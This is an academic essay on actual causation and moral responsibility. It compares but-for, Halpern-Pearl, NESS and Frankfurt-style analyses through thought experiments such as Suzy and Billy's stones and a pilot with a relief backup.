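Ruth's problem comes from a backup rather than a forecast. Her ship carried a relief pilot who would have taken over, so it would very probably have arrived without her. Whether she still caused the arrival depends on what causing something involves. People who conclude from this that she didn't cause it are relying on the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it.

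### The but-for test and Lewis's chains

Courts regularly apply the test by imagining the same events without the defendant's wrongful conduct and asking whether the injury would still have happened. If a speeding driver would have hit the cyclist even at the legal speed, the speeding does not count as a cause under the test. Robertson (2009) quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the test's "virtual universality".

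In philosophy the idea goes back at least to David Hume. In 1748 he defined a cause as something always followed by similar effects, and added that "in other words" the effect would never have existed without it. Wright and Puppe point out in *Causation* (2016) that these are different definitions. The first makes the cause sufficient for the effect, and the second makes it necessary. Collins and colleagues report that theories that developed from the first definition were dominant until 1973, when David Lewis doubted that they could distinguish causes from side effects or from backups that never operated. For example, a falling barometer regularly comes before a storm but doesn't cause it.

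Lewis built his theory on the second definition. One event depends on another if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. To decide what would have happened, he compared possible worlds. "Without the spark there would have been no fire" is true if some world with neither spark nor fire is more like ours than any world with a fire but no spark. He counted one event as a cause of another if the second depends on the first, or if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before.

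Chains of dependence solve some cases of preemption. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) discusses Christopher Hitchcock's story of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee fires and kills the victim. The death doesn't depend on his pulling the trigger, because the supervisor would have fired instead. But it does depend on his bullet being in the air, since by then the supervisor had seen him fire and was no longer going to shoot. The bullet's flight depends on his pulling the trigger, so a chain of dependence connects the trigger to the death. This works only if, when we imagine the bullet missing from the air, we don't infer that the trainee never fired. The same reasoning covers Ruth if there was a point, perhaps at the last bend, after which the relief pilot could no longer have stepped in quickly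 enough.

### When the backup is still on its way

Lewis's chains don't help when the backup stays active until the outcome happens. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. Yet the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. The chain from her throw to the breaking has to pass through her stone hitting the bottle, and the breaking doesn't depend on that either, because Billy's stone would have hit a moment later if hers had missed.

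Philosophers call this late preemption. The assassin's case is early preemption, because the trainee's shot stops the supervisor's plan before the victim dies.

Overdetermination raises a different difficulty. Suppose the two stones strike together and either would have been enough to break the bottle. Neither throw passes the but-for test, and if we conclude that neither was a cause, then nothing the children did broke the bottle. Courts have faced the same problem. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway merged with another fire, and each might have destroyed the claimant's property by itself. Under a strict but-for test, whoever started either fire would escape liability simply because there were two. Preemption and overdetermination are still the usual tests for a new theory, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses them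 as its two model patterns.

### Halpern's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2001 that keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some facts fixed while applying it. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) says this family of definitions is still the most influential account of what caused a particular event.

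We first need a causal model with five variables, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both children throw, so *Suzy throws* = 1 and *Billy throws* = 1. The other three follow from these equations:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws.
- Billy hits = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy has not hit, and 0 otherwise.
- Breaks = 1 if Suzy hits or Billy hits, and 0 otherwise.

According to Halpern's modified definition, a candidate is a cause of an outcome in a given model if it meets three conditions:

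1. The candidate and the outcome both actually happened.
2. We can choose some set of other variables, possibly none, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change the candidate, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions on its own.

If we hold nothing fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under Halpern's definition. The third condition excludes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

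| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | breaks |
| Remove Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | breaks |
| Remove Suzy's throw and hold "Billy hits" at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | survives |
| Remove Billy's throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | breaks |

Suzy threw and the bottle broke, so the first condition holds. The second holds because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, neither stone hits and the bottle survives. The third holds because her throw is a single event with no smaller parts. Her throw is therefore a cause.

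Billy's throw meets the first condition but fails the second. We may hold fixed any combination of three facts: Suzy threw, her stone hit, and Billy's didn't. In all eight combinations, her stone hits and the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws. We could save the bottle by setting "Suzy hits" to 0, but the definition doesn't allow this because, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes, the actual value is 1. Billy's throw isn't part of a joint cause either. Any combination of changes that saves the bottle has to remove Suzy's throw or her hit. Each of these is a cause on its own, so the third condition excludes Billy's throw from the combination.

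The earlier versions also let us set variables to values they didn't actually have. We could suppose that Billy never threw, which would make the breaking depend on Suzy, but supposing that Suzy never threw would make Billy look like a cause, so Halpern and Pearl had to add a further condition to exclude him. Even then, the definitions gave some strange results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, the count would have been 9–2–8, and A and C would have tied if one of B's supporters had also switched to C. On the earlier definitions, then, a vote *for B* helped to cause A's victory. The modified definition rules this out because those eight people didn't actually vote for C.

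To apply Halpern's method to Ruth, we hold fixed the fact that the relief pilot did not take over and suppose that Ruth did nothing. His definition uses equations without probabilities, so we also assume that a ship with nobody steering would have run aground that morning. Ruth's steering then caused the arrival, just as Ada's did.

This answers anyone who infers that Ruth did not cause the arrival from the fact that it would have happened without her. It doesn't refute the difference view, because Ruth could have caused the arrival and still have added only 0.01. Halpern asks what would have happened if Ruth had done nothing and the relief pilot had stayed in his cabin, whereas a harbour authority deciding whether to employ Ruth should ask what would happen without her if the relief pilot did his job. Whether someone can be responsible for an outcome she had no power to prevent is a further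 question.

Halpern's definition treats overdetermination differently. In his example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Removing only the match doesn't save the forest, even if we hold the facts about the lightning fixed, because the lightning actually struck. We have to remove both, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the wood had been so wet that it took both to start the fire, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern thinks it is arguably an advantage that his definition can distinguish the two fires. Someone who wants to say that the match and the lightning each caused the first fire may see this as a defect, though how much credit each contributor deserves is a separate matter.

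### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars developed another solution, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something was a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the solution first, and Wright (1985) built on their work and developed it in detail in *Causation in Tort Law*. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes Hart and Honoré's test as largely identical to Wright's. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, judged Wright's work on actual causation the most successful and influential in the field in recent years.

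A candidate passes the test if it was necessary *to the set*, even if the outcome would have happened without it. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who recognised that several sets of conditions may each be enough for the same effect. With the two fires, one set contains the first fire and the dry timber, and another contains the second fire and the dry timber. Each fire is necessary to its own set, so each is a cause in its own right, not just part of a joint cause as it is under Halpern's modified definition.

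The case of Suzy and Billy is harder because both throws seem to belong to a sufficient set. Suzy's does, but an accurate throw at an intact bottle is enough to break it, so Billy's seems to as well. Halpern (2014) makes this objection in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* using one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Together, the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone isn't, so the poisoning appears to be a cause.

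Wright replies that the poison causes Pamela's death only if she is still alive when it takes effect, and she wasn't. Similarly, Billy's stone shatters the bottle only if the bottle is still intact when the stone arrives. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial but doesn't see how it helps the test. If Claire poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, Pamela will die whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect, so the list of conditions is sufficient without that one. He also asks where the list should end, since some people might be immune to the poison and somebody might have given her an antidote.

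Halpern's objection works if "sufficient" means only that the outcome is bound to follow, but Wright means that everything a causal law requires to produce the outcome actually occurred. The law connecting poison with death requires the poison to act on a living body, and that never happened. Halpern complains that Wright doesn't define causal laws or say which of them are relevant, and thinks that a proper definition will need causal models. Several researchers, including Halpern and Beckers, have since used causal models to define the test. In these versions, Billy's throw can lead to the breaking only through the variable "Billy hits", which is 0, so his throw is not a cause. The legal test seems to need equations much like Halpern's to reach the right answer, but it still handles the two fires more simply.

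The two approaches also differ over contributions that add up. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company passes the but-for test. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough, and Halpern's modified definition counts only the two together as a cause. If it takes 80, that definition counts only A, because A's 100 kilograms would kill the fish with or without B's waste. Under the legal test, B is also a cause if we may treat "A dumped at least 20 kilograms" as one of the actual conditions. That condition guarantees that the fish die when combined with B's 60 kilograms, but not on its own. Halpern says that the law would typically count B as a contributor, but he doesn't claim to know the right answer.

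Wright and Puppe also explain why "it would have happened anyway" can be a good defence in court even when the defendant caused the harm. The law separately limits liability for harm that would almost certainly have happened anyway through some other condition that nobody is responsible for. They call this the "no worse off" limitation and say that people often confuse it with the but-for test. Suppose a driver wrecks a shed that a flood would have swept away an hour later. He caused the damage, but may owe little or nothing for it because the owner is no worse off. Defenders of the production and difference views could settle part of their dispute over Ruth in the same way, by agreeing that she caused the arrival and disagreeing about what that entitles her to.

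### Starting from an open question

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have tried to analyse causation without relying on the but-for comparison. According to Beckers, they have published seven definitions in seven papers. To apply their latest, from 2025, we keep the equations for everything downstream of the candidate cause, and as many of the actual facts as we can while leaving open whether the candidate and the outcome happened. We then add the fact that the candidate happened. If the outcome follows, the candidate was a cause, provided that the facts we left out meet a condition about what is normal.

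To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we keep the fact that Billy's stone did not hit but forget that he threw it. If we remembered both facts, we could work out that her stone must have hit, since otherwise his would have. When we then add Suzy's throw, her stone hits and the bottle breaks, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we keep the fact that his stone did not hit but forget that Suzy's did, because her hit would settle that the bottle broke. When we then add his throw, we can infer nothing about the bottle, so his throw is not a cause. If the two stones hit simultaneously, we forget about both stones and then add either throw. The bottle breaks each time, so each throw is a cause.

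| | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | Each of two simultaneous throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Lewis (1973) | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern (2015) | cause | not a cause | part of a joint cause |
| Sufficient-set test | cause | not a cause, if "sufficient" has Wright's stricter sense | cause |
| Andreas and Günther (2025) | cause | not a cause | cause |

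Andreas and Günther say that their approach doesn't involve working out what would have happened without the cause, and they regard this as an important advantage. But Beckers proves that their definition gives the same verdicts in every causal model if we replace the requirement that the retained facts leave the outcome open with the requirement that they don't guarantee the outcome when the candidate is absent. This is because the retained facts already guarantee the breaking if Suzy throws. If they also guaranteed it when she didn't throw, they wouldn't leave it open.

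Beckers accepts that, in general, two definitions can always agree and still give different explanations of *why* something is a cause. But he replies that Andreas and Günther defended their approach mainly by claiming that it gives better verdicts, and a counterfactual definition gives exactly the same ones. His proof doesn't rescue the ordinary but-for test, because the equivalent definition still holds Billy's miss fixed and leaves out his throw. It does prevent a defender of the production view from using Andreas and Günther's analysis to show that causation has nothing to do with counterfactuals.

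### Choosing the variables

These verdicts depend on the model. If we leave out the two "hits" variables and write only that the bottle breaks if either child throws, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable. The model is then the same as the one for the forest fire, and under Halpern's definition the two throws are a joint cause. He adds the "hits" variables because we blame Suzy on the grounds that *her* stone hit, and the model has to be able to represent that.

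But adding variables can also change a verdict that seemed settled. Halpern returns to the forest fire and adds a variable for "the match alone started it", which is 0 because lightning also struck. The fire now happens if there is lightning or if the match alone starts it. If we hold the new variable at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The match is no longer even part of a cause, because the lightning still burns the forest without it, although the events are the same as before. If we also add variables for "the lightning alone" and "both together", the lightning and the match each become a cause by themselves.

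Halpern thinks this is a virtue. A modeller who includes only the one variable has shown that she cares about the lightning's role and not the match's. In his 2014 paper he adds that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model describes the situation better, and that it helps to argue about that openly. This is reasonable for an engineer with a particular question, but less reassuring in a dispute over credit, where each side may have an interest in which variables are chosen. Halpern gives no general rule for choosing between models, so we have to look for reasons in each case. In Suzy's case there is a good reason to use a model that includes whose stone hit the bottle, since anyone watching could see it.

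### Appeals to what is normal

Sometimes two situations have the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts. An assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this puts an antidote in the coffee, and the man survives. He survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire, but few would say the antidote caused the man's survival.

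Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than the equations. He and Hitchcock later developed a rule that a cause can be tested only against imagined situations at least as normal as what actually happened. Testing the antidote means imagining a poisoned cup with no antidote, which is arguably not as normal as a harmless cup of coffee, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause. The rule also helps with a case in which the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so Halpern's definition on its own gives the bodyguard causal credit for defeating a threat that he provoked. The normality rule removes that credit, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

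But the same rule may take away Ruth's causal role. Ned Hall describes an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, and the train arrives exactly as it would have otherwise. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. But suppose the model has one variable for "goes left" and another for "goes right". If we hold "goes left" at 0 and remove the flip, the train never arrives, so Halpern's definition makes the flip a cause, for the same reason that it makes Ruth's steering a cause. He avoids this result by pointing out that it is abnormal for a train not to go left when the switch is set to the left. It is also abnormal for a relief pilot to stay in his cabin while nobody is steering, so a strict use of the rule would mean that Ruth did not cause her ship's arrival.

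Beckers finds the same problem in Andreas and Günther's recent definitions. He continues the assassin's story in a hospital, where the victim is barely alive. A trainee surgeon operates and saves him, while her supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The equations are the same as before, and it seems just as clear that the trainee caused the outcome. To get that result, we have to ignore the supervisor's readiness to step in, but under the definitions we can ignore such a fact only if it departs from what is normal or right. Being ready to murder someone meets that condition and being ready to save a patient doesn't, so the definitions imply that the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon didn't cause the survival. Ruth would similarly lose her causal role because her backup was conscientious, and she might get it back if he had been a stowaway with no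 right to take the helm.

We can better separate Ruth's case from the railway engineer's by asking which combinations of facts are possible. "Goes left" and "goes right" describe one train, which has to go one way or the other as long as it keeps moving. We can therefore use a single variable for the track it takes, and the flip is then no longer a cause under Halpern's definition. Ruth and the relief pilot need separate variables because they are two people, and both could fail on the same morning. A single variable for "who steers" could be used to deny Ruth credit, but it would leave out the possibility that nobody steers, which is what ships have pilots to prevent. This argument depends on judging which model is better, and it won't settle every case. But it explains the difference between the two cases without making Ruth's causal role depend on whether her colleague was doing his duty.

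### Preventing what would have prevented it

The examples so far favour the idea behind the production view, since a continuous process connects Suzy and Ruth to the outcome but not Billy or the relief pilot. Cases of *double prevention*, in which someone stops something that would have stopped the outcome, are harder to reconcile with this idea.

Suppose a barge breaks loose and drifts towards the channel, where Ada's ship would hit it and sink. Omar, who runs a harbour tug, tows the barge away, and Ada's ship later arrives safely. The arrival depended on Omar, so he passes the but-for test. But no process connects him to the ship, which made the same passage it would have made if there had never been a barge. If producing an outcome requires a continuous chain of events leading up to it, Omar did not produce the arrival. On the production view, he would then earn no credit for it, which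 seems unfair to him and to everyone else whose job is to prevent accidents.

Many ordinary actions work by removing obstacles, so a defender can't easily say that only pushing and pulling count as producing an outcome, and that Omar deserves credit of some other kind. In many guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, and doesn't push anything towards the target. If removing an obstacle can't be part of producing an outcome, a trainee assassin with such a gun didn't produce his victim's death, although that looked like a clear case of production.

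The defender could instead count removing an obstacle as a way of steering events. This is more plausible, but the barge was an obstacle only because the ship *would have* hit it, so the production view would then rely on a counterfactual too. Hall, who separated production from dependence, would say that Omar caused the arrival in the sense of dependence. But if a second tug was standing by to deal with the barge, the arrival didn't depend on Omar, and there is still no chain from him to the ship. Halpern's definition can handle this case by holding fixed the fact that the second tug stayed where it was. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists among recent refinements a 2018 definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens that combines production with dependence. Combining them seems the right direction if neither is enough alone.

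### Describing the outcome more finely

A defender of the but-for test may think these more complicated accounts are unnecessary. Billy's stone would have broken the bottle half a second later and sent the glass in a different direction, so the particular breaking that occurred would not have happened without Suzy. If we describe the outcome that finely, her throw passes the ordinary test.

One difficulty is that almost everything else counts as a cause too. A friend who calls out to Suzy and makes her throw two seconds late becomes a cause of the breaking at that moment, although all he did was delay it. So does a gust of wind that slightly slows her stone. Lewis had the same kind of worry about the doctor who keeps a patient alive for four more minutes. The method also finds no causation when the backup would have produced an outcome identical in every detail, as Hall stipulates about the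 train. That is the right answer for the switch, but the method would also rule out Ruth as a cause if a relief pilot would have brought the ship in at the same minute and to the same berth.

Halpern notes that a model of the bottle can include separate variables for whether it is broken at each moment, without changing anything essential in his analysis. Such a model distinguishes whether the bottle broke at exactly noon, which depended on Suzy, from whether it was broken by the end of the day, which didn't depend on either child alone. The bottle's owner presumably cares much more about the second. Similarly, suppose a slower relief pilot would have made Ruth's ship late, and the shipowner would have paid a penalty for lateness. He has good reason to credit her with the penalty he avoided, but on the difference view that doesn't entitle her to credit for saving the ship.

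## Responsibility when the outcome could not have been prevented

On Halpern's definition, Ruth caused her ship's arrival even though a relief pilot was ready to take over. But causing an outcome isn't enough to make a person answerable for it, and many people think praise and blame also require some power to make things go differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes statements like "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice" as appeals to the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided.

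This principle is about acts, and Ruth satisfies it because she was free to stay in her cabin, even though she had no power over the outcome. But the debate about outcomes grew out of a famous attack on this principle.

### Frankfurt's standby controller

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, begins by imagining that Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones does it. If he panicked, forgot his earlier decision and acted out of fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. If he is so stubborn that no threat could move him, he is responsible, but then the threat did not take away his alternatives. In a more interesting version, Jones is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat but acted only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would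 have been without the threat.

A critic can object that this Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to do a particular thing but prefers to keep his own involvement hidden. Black is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to choose something else. Readers may imagine Black using any method they think would leave Jones no alternative, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain. Jones, for his own reasons, chooses what Black wanted, so Black does nothing.

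Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's presence doesn't help explain the act and should not affect our judgement of it. "I couldn't have done otherwise" normally excuses a person because we assume it explains what he did. Frankfurt therefore proposes a different principle, under which a person isn't responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

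The principle includes the word "only" because of determinism. If determined people can't do otherwise, and they act as they do because of the causes that determine them, then without "only" the principle would excuse everyone in a deterministic world. With it, a person may still be responsible if he also acted because he really wanted to. But people can agree about Jones without accepting this more generous principle. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept what Frankfurt says about his examples. Black is more like Ruth's relief pilot than like determinism, because he contributes nothing to Jones's act, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature lead to every step of it.

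### Van Inwagen's principle about outcomes

According to Fischer and Ravizza's *The Inevitable* (1992), Peter van Inwagen proposed in 1978 the principle that a person is morally responsible for a consequence of what she does only if she was able, at some relevant time, to prevent it.

Van Inwagen's principle resembles the difference view, but the two can disagree. The difference view compares what happened with the no-effort case, while van Inwagen asks whether *anything* the person could have done would have prevented the outcome. Ruth could perhaps have put her ship on the rocks before the relief pilot reached the helm. If so, she satisfies van Inwagen's principle even though she added only 0.01 to the chance of arrival. The principle counts against her only if the relief pilot would have corrected sabotage as well as idleness, and never fails. The rest of this discussion assumes both.

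Fischer and Ravizza test the principle with a case they call Assassin. Sam plans to kill the mayor and tells his friend Jack. Jack is pleased but worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it if he wavered. Sam never wavers and shoots the mayor, and the device only monitors him. If he had wavered, the device would have made him shoot the mayor anyway, though that would have been a different shooting because it would have had a different causal history. Fischer and Ravizza think Sam is responsible for the general fact that someone shot the mayor, a fact he could not have prevented.

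Robert Heinaman also rejects van Inwagen's principle, but he constructed a reply on van Inwagen's behalf. Given Jack's device, the fact that someone shot the mayor amounts to the fact that either Sam shot him unprompted or Sam shot him because of the device. Perhaps Sam can't be responsible for such an either-or fact, just as he isn't responsible for the fact that either he shot the mayor or grass is green. But grass would be green whatever Sam did, whereas neither half of the statement about the shooting would have been true if Sam had held his fire and the device had stayed off.

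A case with two real gunmen is a stronger objection to van Inwagen's principle. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the president at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither assassin could have prevented the death, so the principle implies that neither is responsible for it, although each may be responsible for firing. Fischer and Ravizza find it implausible that nobody is even partly responsible for the president's death.

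But another of their cases, Missile, supports van Inwagen. Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it towards a less populous part of the city. She may well be responsible for where in the city it lands, but she doesn't seem responsible for it hitting Washington. An adequate theory has to explain why Sam is responsible for an outcome he couldn't prevent and Joan isn't.

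Fischer and Ravizza introduced Assassin and Missile in *Responsibility and Inevitability* (1991). According to Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), the beach cases in the table below also come from that article. Ravizza's *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility* (1994) describes Avalanche, and Erosion is a companion case with a natural backup.

| Case | Who acts, and how | Backup or obstacle | Verdict |
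|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin | Sam shoots the mayor | Jack's device would have made him do it | Responsible for the mayor's death |
| Avalanche | Betty sets off explosives, and the avalanche crushes an enemy base | Ralph, hiding below her, would have started an avalanche in time | Responsible for the base's destruction |
| Erosion | Betty does the same | The melting glacier would have released an avalanche in time | Responsible for the base's destruction |
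| Missile | Joan deflects a missile within the city | The missile is already in flight and she can't stop it | Responsible for where it lands, not for its hitting the city |
| Hero | Matthew rescues a struggling child | Irresistible guilt would have driven him in if he had considered not helping | Responsible for saving the child |
| Sloth | John sees a struggling child and walks on | The child was about to drown and he could not have got there | Responsible for not trying, not for failing to save the child |
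| Shark | John does the same | Sharks would have eaten him on the way | Responsible for not trying, not for failing to save the child |

The two avalanche cases also bear on an argument by van Inwagen that doesn't mention the ability to do otherwise. It relies on the rule that if nobody is responsible for one fact, or for that fact leading to a second, then nobody is responsible for the second. For example, if nobody is responsible for a cobra biting John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that he dies that day if it bites him, then nobody seems responsible for his dying that day. Since nobody is responsible for the distant past or the laws of nature, the rule implies that in a deterministic world nobody is responsible for anything.

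Ravizza points out that Betty isn't responsible for Ralph's presence, or for the fact that his presence guarantees the destruction of the base, yet she is at least partly responsible for the destruction. Her case refutes a version of the rule that concerns what one particular person is responsible for. It doesn't strictly refute van Inwagen's version, which concerns what *nobody* is responsible for, because Betty's commanding officer may be responsible for sending Ralph. Nobody is responsible for the melting glacier in Erosion, so that case meets van Inwagen's condition.

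A defender of van Inwagen could restrict the rule to cases with only one route to the outcome. This would exclude Betty's case, where both her explosives and the melting ice are potential routes to the destruction of the base. A deterministic world without backups has only the route that events actually take, so the restricted rule would still threaten everyone's responsibility. But it would no longer support denying Ruth credit because she had a relief pilot.

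### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control to explain the difference between Sam and Joan. Someone who steers her car to the right has *guidance control* of its movement, because she guides it that way. If she could also have steered it to the left, she has *regulative control* as well. Suppose the steering has a fault she doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right even if she had tried to turn left. She turns right and the steering responds normally, so she has guidance control but not regulative control. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires only guidance control.

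This needs a more exact test, since a sleepwalker could turn a steering wheel too. Fischer and Ravizza examine the mechanism that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. They keep the type of mechanism fixed and ask whether, in some possible situation with the same laws of nature, the person has a reason to act differently and does so for that reason. If so, the mechanism is *weakly reasons-responsive*. Sam acts from ordinary deliberation, which would presumably have led him to hold his fire if, say, the mayor had dropped the tax policy he hated. Jack's device would have stopped him from holding his fire, but it is a different mechanism and never operated.

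Weak responsiveness is easy to satisfy, since one possible incentive is enough. Fischer and Ravizza also define a strong version, which requires that the person would respond to any sufficient reason. That would be too strict a condition for blame, because people who knowingly act against their better judgement would fail it. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) attributes an intermediate condition to Fischer and Ravizza, on which the mechanism must be moderately responsive to a range of reasons, including moral ones.

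Responsibility for an outcome has a further requirement, because events also have to lead from the person's movements to the outcome. Fischer and Ravizza require that the person could have acted differently in the following sense:

1. The same type of mechanism could have led her to do something else, in response to a reason.
2. If she had done that, the outcome would not have happened, provided that the same type of process was at work outside her and nothing new set off another chain of events leading to the outcome.

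They call an event that would start such a chain a *triggering event*. The second step excludes triggering events that didn't actually happen and keeps those that did.

Ruth passes the test. If she had had a good reason to stay off the bridge, such as a fever, her deliberation would have kept her off it. We leave out the relief pilot's taking the helm because it is a triggering event that never happened, so in that case the ship runs aground. Sam passes for the same reason. Joan fails because Elizabeth did launch the missile, and it hits Washington whatever Joan does.

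Excluding the unused backup is like holding fixed the fact that the relief pilot stayed in his cabin, as Halpern does in his definition of causation, so it is open to a similar objection. Halpern has no general rule for choosing variables, and Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have none for deciding whether two mechanisms or processes are of the same type. They hope that we will be unsure about the type only where we are also unsure about responsibility. This seems reasonable for Ruth, since her steering and the relief pilot's are plainly different processes, but it would be less helpful where a person and her backup worked closely together.

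The test also needs adjusting for the two assassins. The second bullet really was fired, so unless we set it aside, the president dies whatever the first assassin does. Fischer and Ravizza say that their definition isn't meant for such cases. They suggest judging each assassin by setting aside the other's bullet and checking whether the assassin's action belonged to a responsive sequence that was enough to kill. The same adjustment doesn't make Joan responsible, because without Elizabeth's missile she has nothing to deflect, and nothing she does is enough to bomb the city.

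On Heinaman's simpler account, a person is responsible for a fact if something he knowingly and intentionally does helps to explain it. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would make Joan responsible for the bombing of Washington. If Sam's shot helps to explain why the mayor died in some way or other, they say, then Joan's deflection equally helps to explain why the missile hit the city somewhere or other. Heinaman could reasonably deny that the two are equal, because Sam's shot started the process that killed the mayor, while Joan only redirected one already under way, just as the railway engineer who flips a switch changes the train's track but not whether it arrives.

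### "She would have done it even if..."

Someone who would have done the same thing even if things had been different would not necessarily have done it whatever happened, though people sometimes argue from one to the other. *Counterfactuals, irrelevant semifactuals and the $1.000.000 bet* (Gundersen and Kallestrup, 2023) illustrates the mistake with an example in which you have read the first sentence of a paper. You would have read it even if a butterfly in Brazil had drunk some extra nectar at breakfast, since the butterfly is irrelevant. It doesn't follow that you would have read it if someone had offered you a million dollars not to.

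Yet a short argument seems to show that anything that happened would have happened under any condition. It needs two assumptions. The first is that if something happened and a condition is irrelevant to it, it would also have happened under that condition. The second is that a condition is relevant only if the thing would happen with it and would not happen without it. Suppose, as seems obvious, that you would not have read the sentence if offered the money. Then the offer is irrelevant by the second assumption, because you would not have read the sentence with it. But by the first assumption, you would have read the sentence despite the offer, which contradicts what we supposed. The same reasoning works for any other condition.

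Gundersen and Kallestrup say the argument relies on an ambiguity in "would". Suppose a man has received a large parking fine. "If I had told you a joke, I would *still* have received a fine" is true, because the joke would not have prevented the fine. "If I had told you a joke, I would *consequently* have received a fine" is false, because jokes don't lead to fines. The test for relevance uses the second sense and the conclusion uses the first, so the argument fails once we distinguish the two. They only sketch this solution and leave a full theory of the two senses for later work.

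The distinction helps with claims about character. We learn nothing about Sam from the fact that he would still have shot the mayor if the butterfly had fed. If no bribe or argument would have stopped him, his deliberation would not be responsive to reasons, and on Fischer and Ravizza's account he would lack guidance control. If he would still have shot the mayor after wavering, the cause would be Jack's device rather than Sam's character.

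But Gundersen and Kallestrup's notion of relevance doesn't distinguish a butterfly from a cause with a backup. They consider a soldier who shoots a convict while a second soldier stands ready to do so. The first soldier's shot kills the convict, but it isn't relevant in their sense because the death doesn't depend on it. They accept this because they take relevance and causation to be different notions. "Ruth's ship would still have arrived without her" is therefore true in the same sense as the statement about the butterfly, and we have to look at what actually happened to learn that Ruth brought the ship in.

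Carolina Sartorio, in her book *Causation and Free Will* (2016), argues that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act. Fischer and Ravizza also focus on the actual sequence of events, but they test it by asking what the same mechanism would have done in other situations. Sartorio instead counts absences among the actual causes. Sam shoots partly because he has no reason to refrain that he considers strong enough. For an addict who would take a drug whatever the consequences, the absence of such reasons is not a cause, because their presence would not have stopped him. On her view, the two men's acts therefore differ in their actual causes.

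How far Sartorio's view avoids counterfactuals depends on what makes an absence a cause. In Gundersen and Kallestrup's illustration of Lewis's view, a gardener's failure to water the plants killed them because they would have lived if he had watered them. If Sartorio accepted that explanation, she would still be relying on what would have happened otherwise. She could avoid this by treating causation as more basic than counterfactuals, but then we would need another way to tell which of the countless absences were causes. Either way, her view treats Ada and Ruth alike, because the relief pilot did nothing to bring about what Ruth did.

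### Does Jones really have no alternative?

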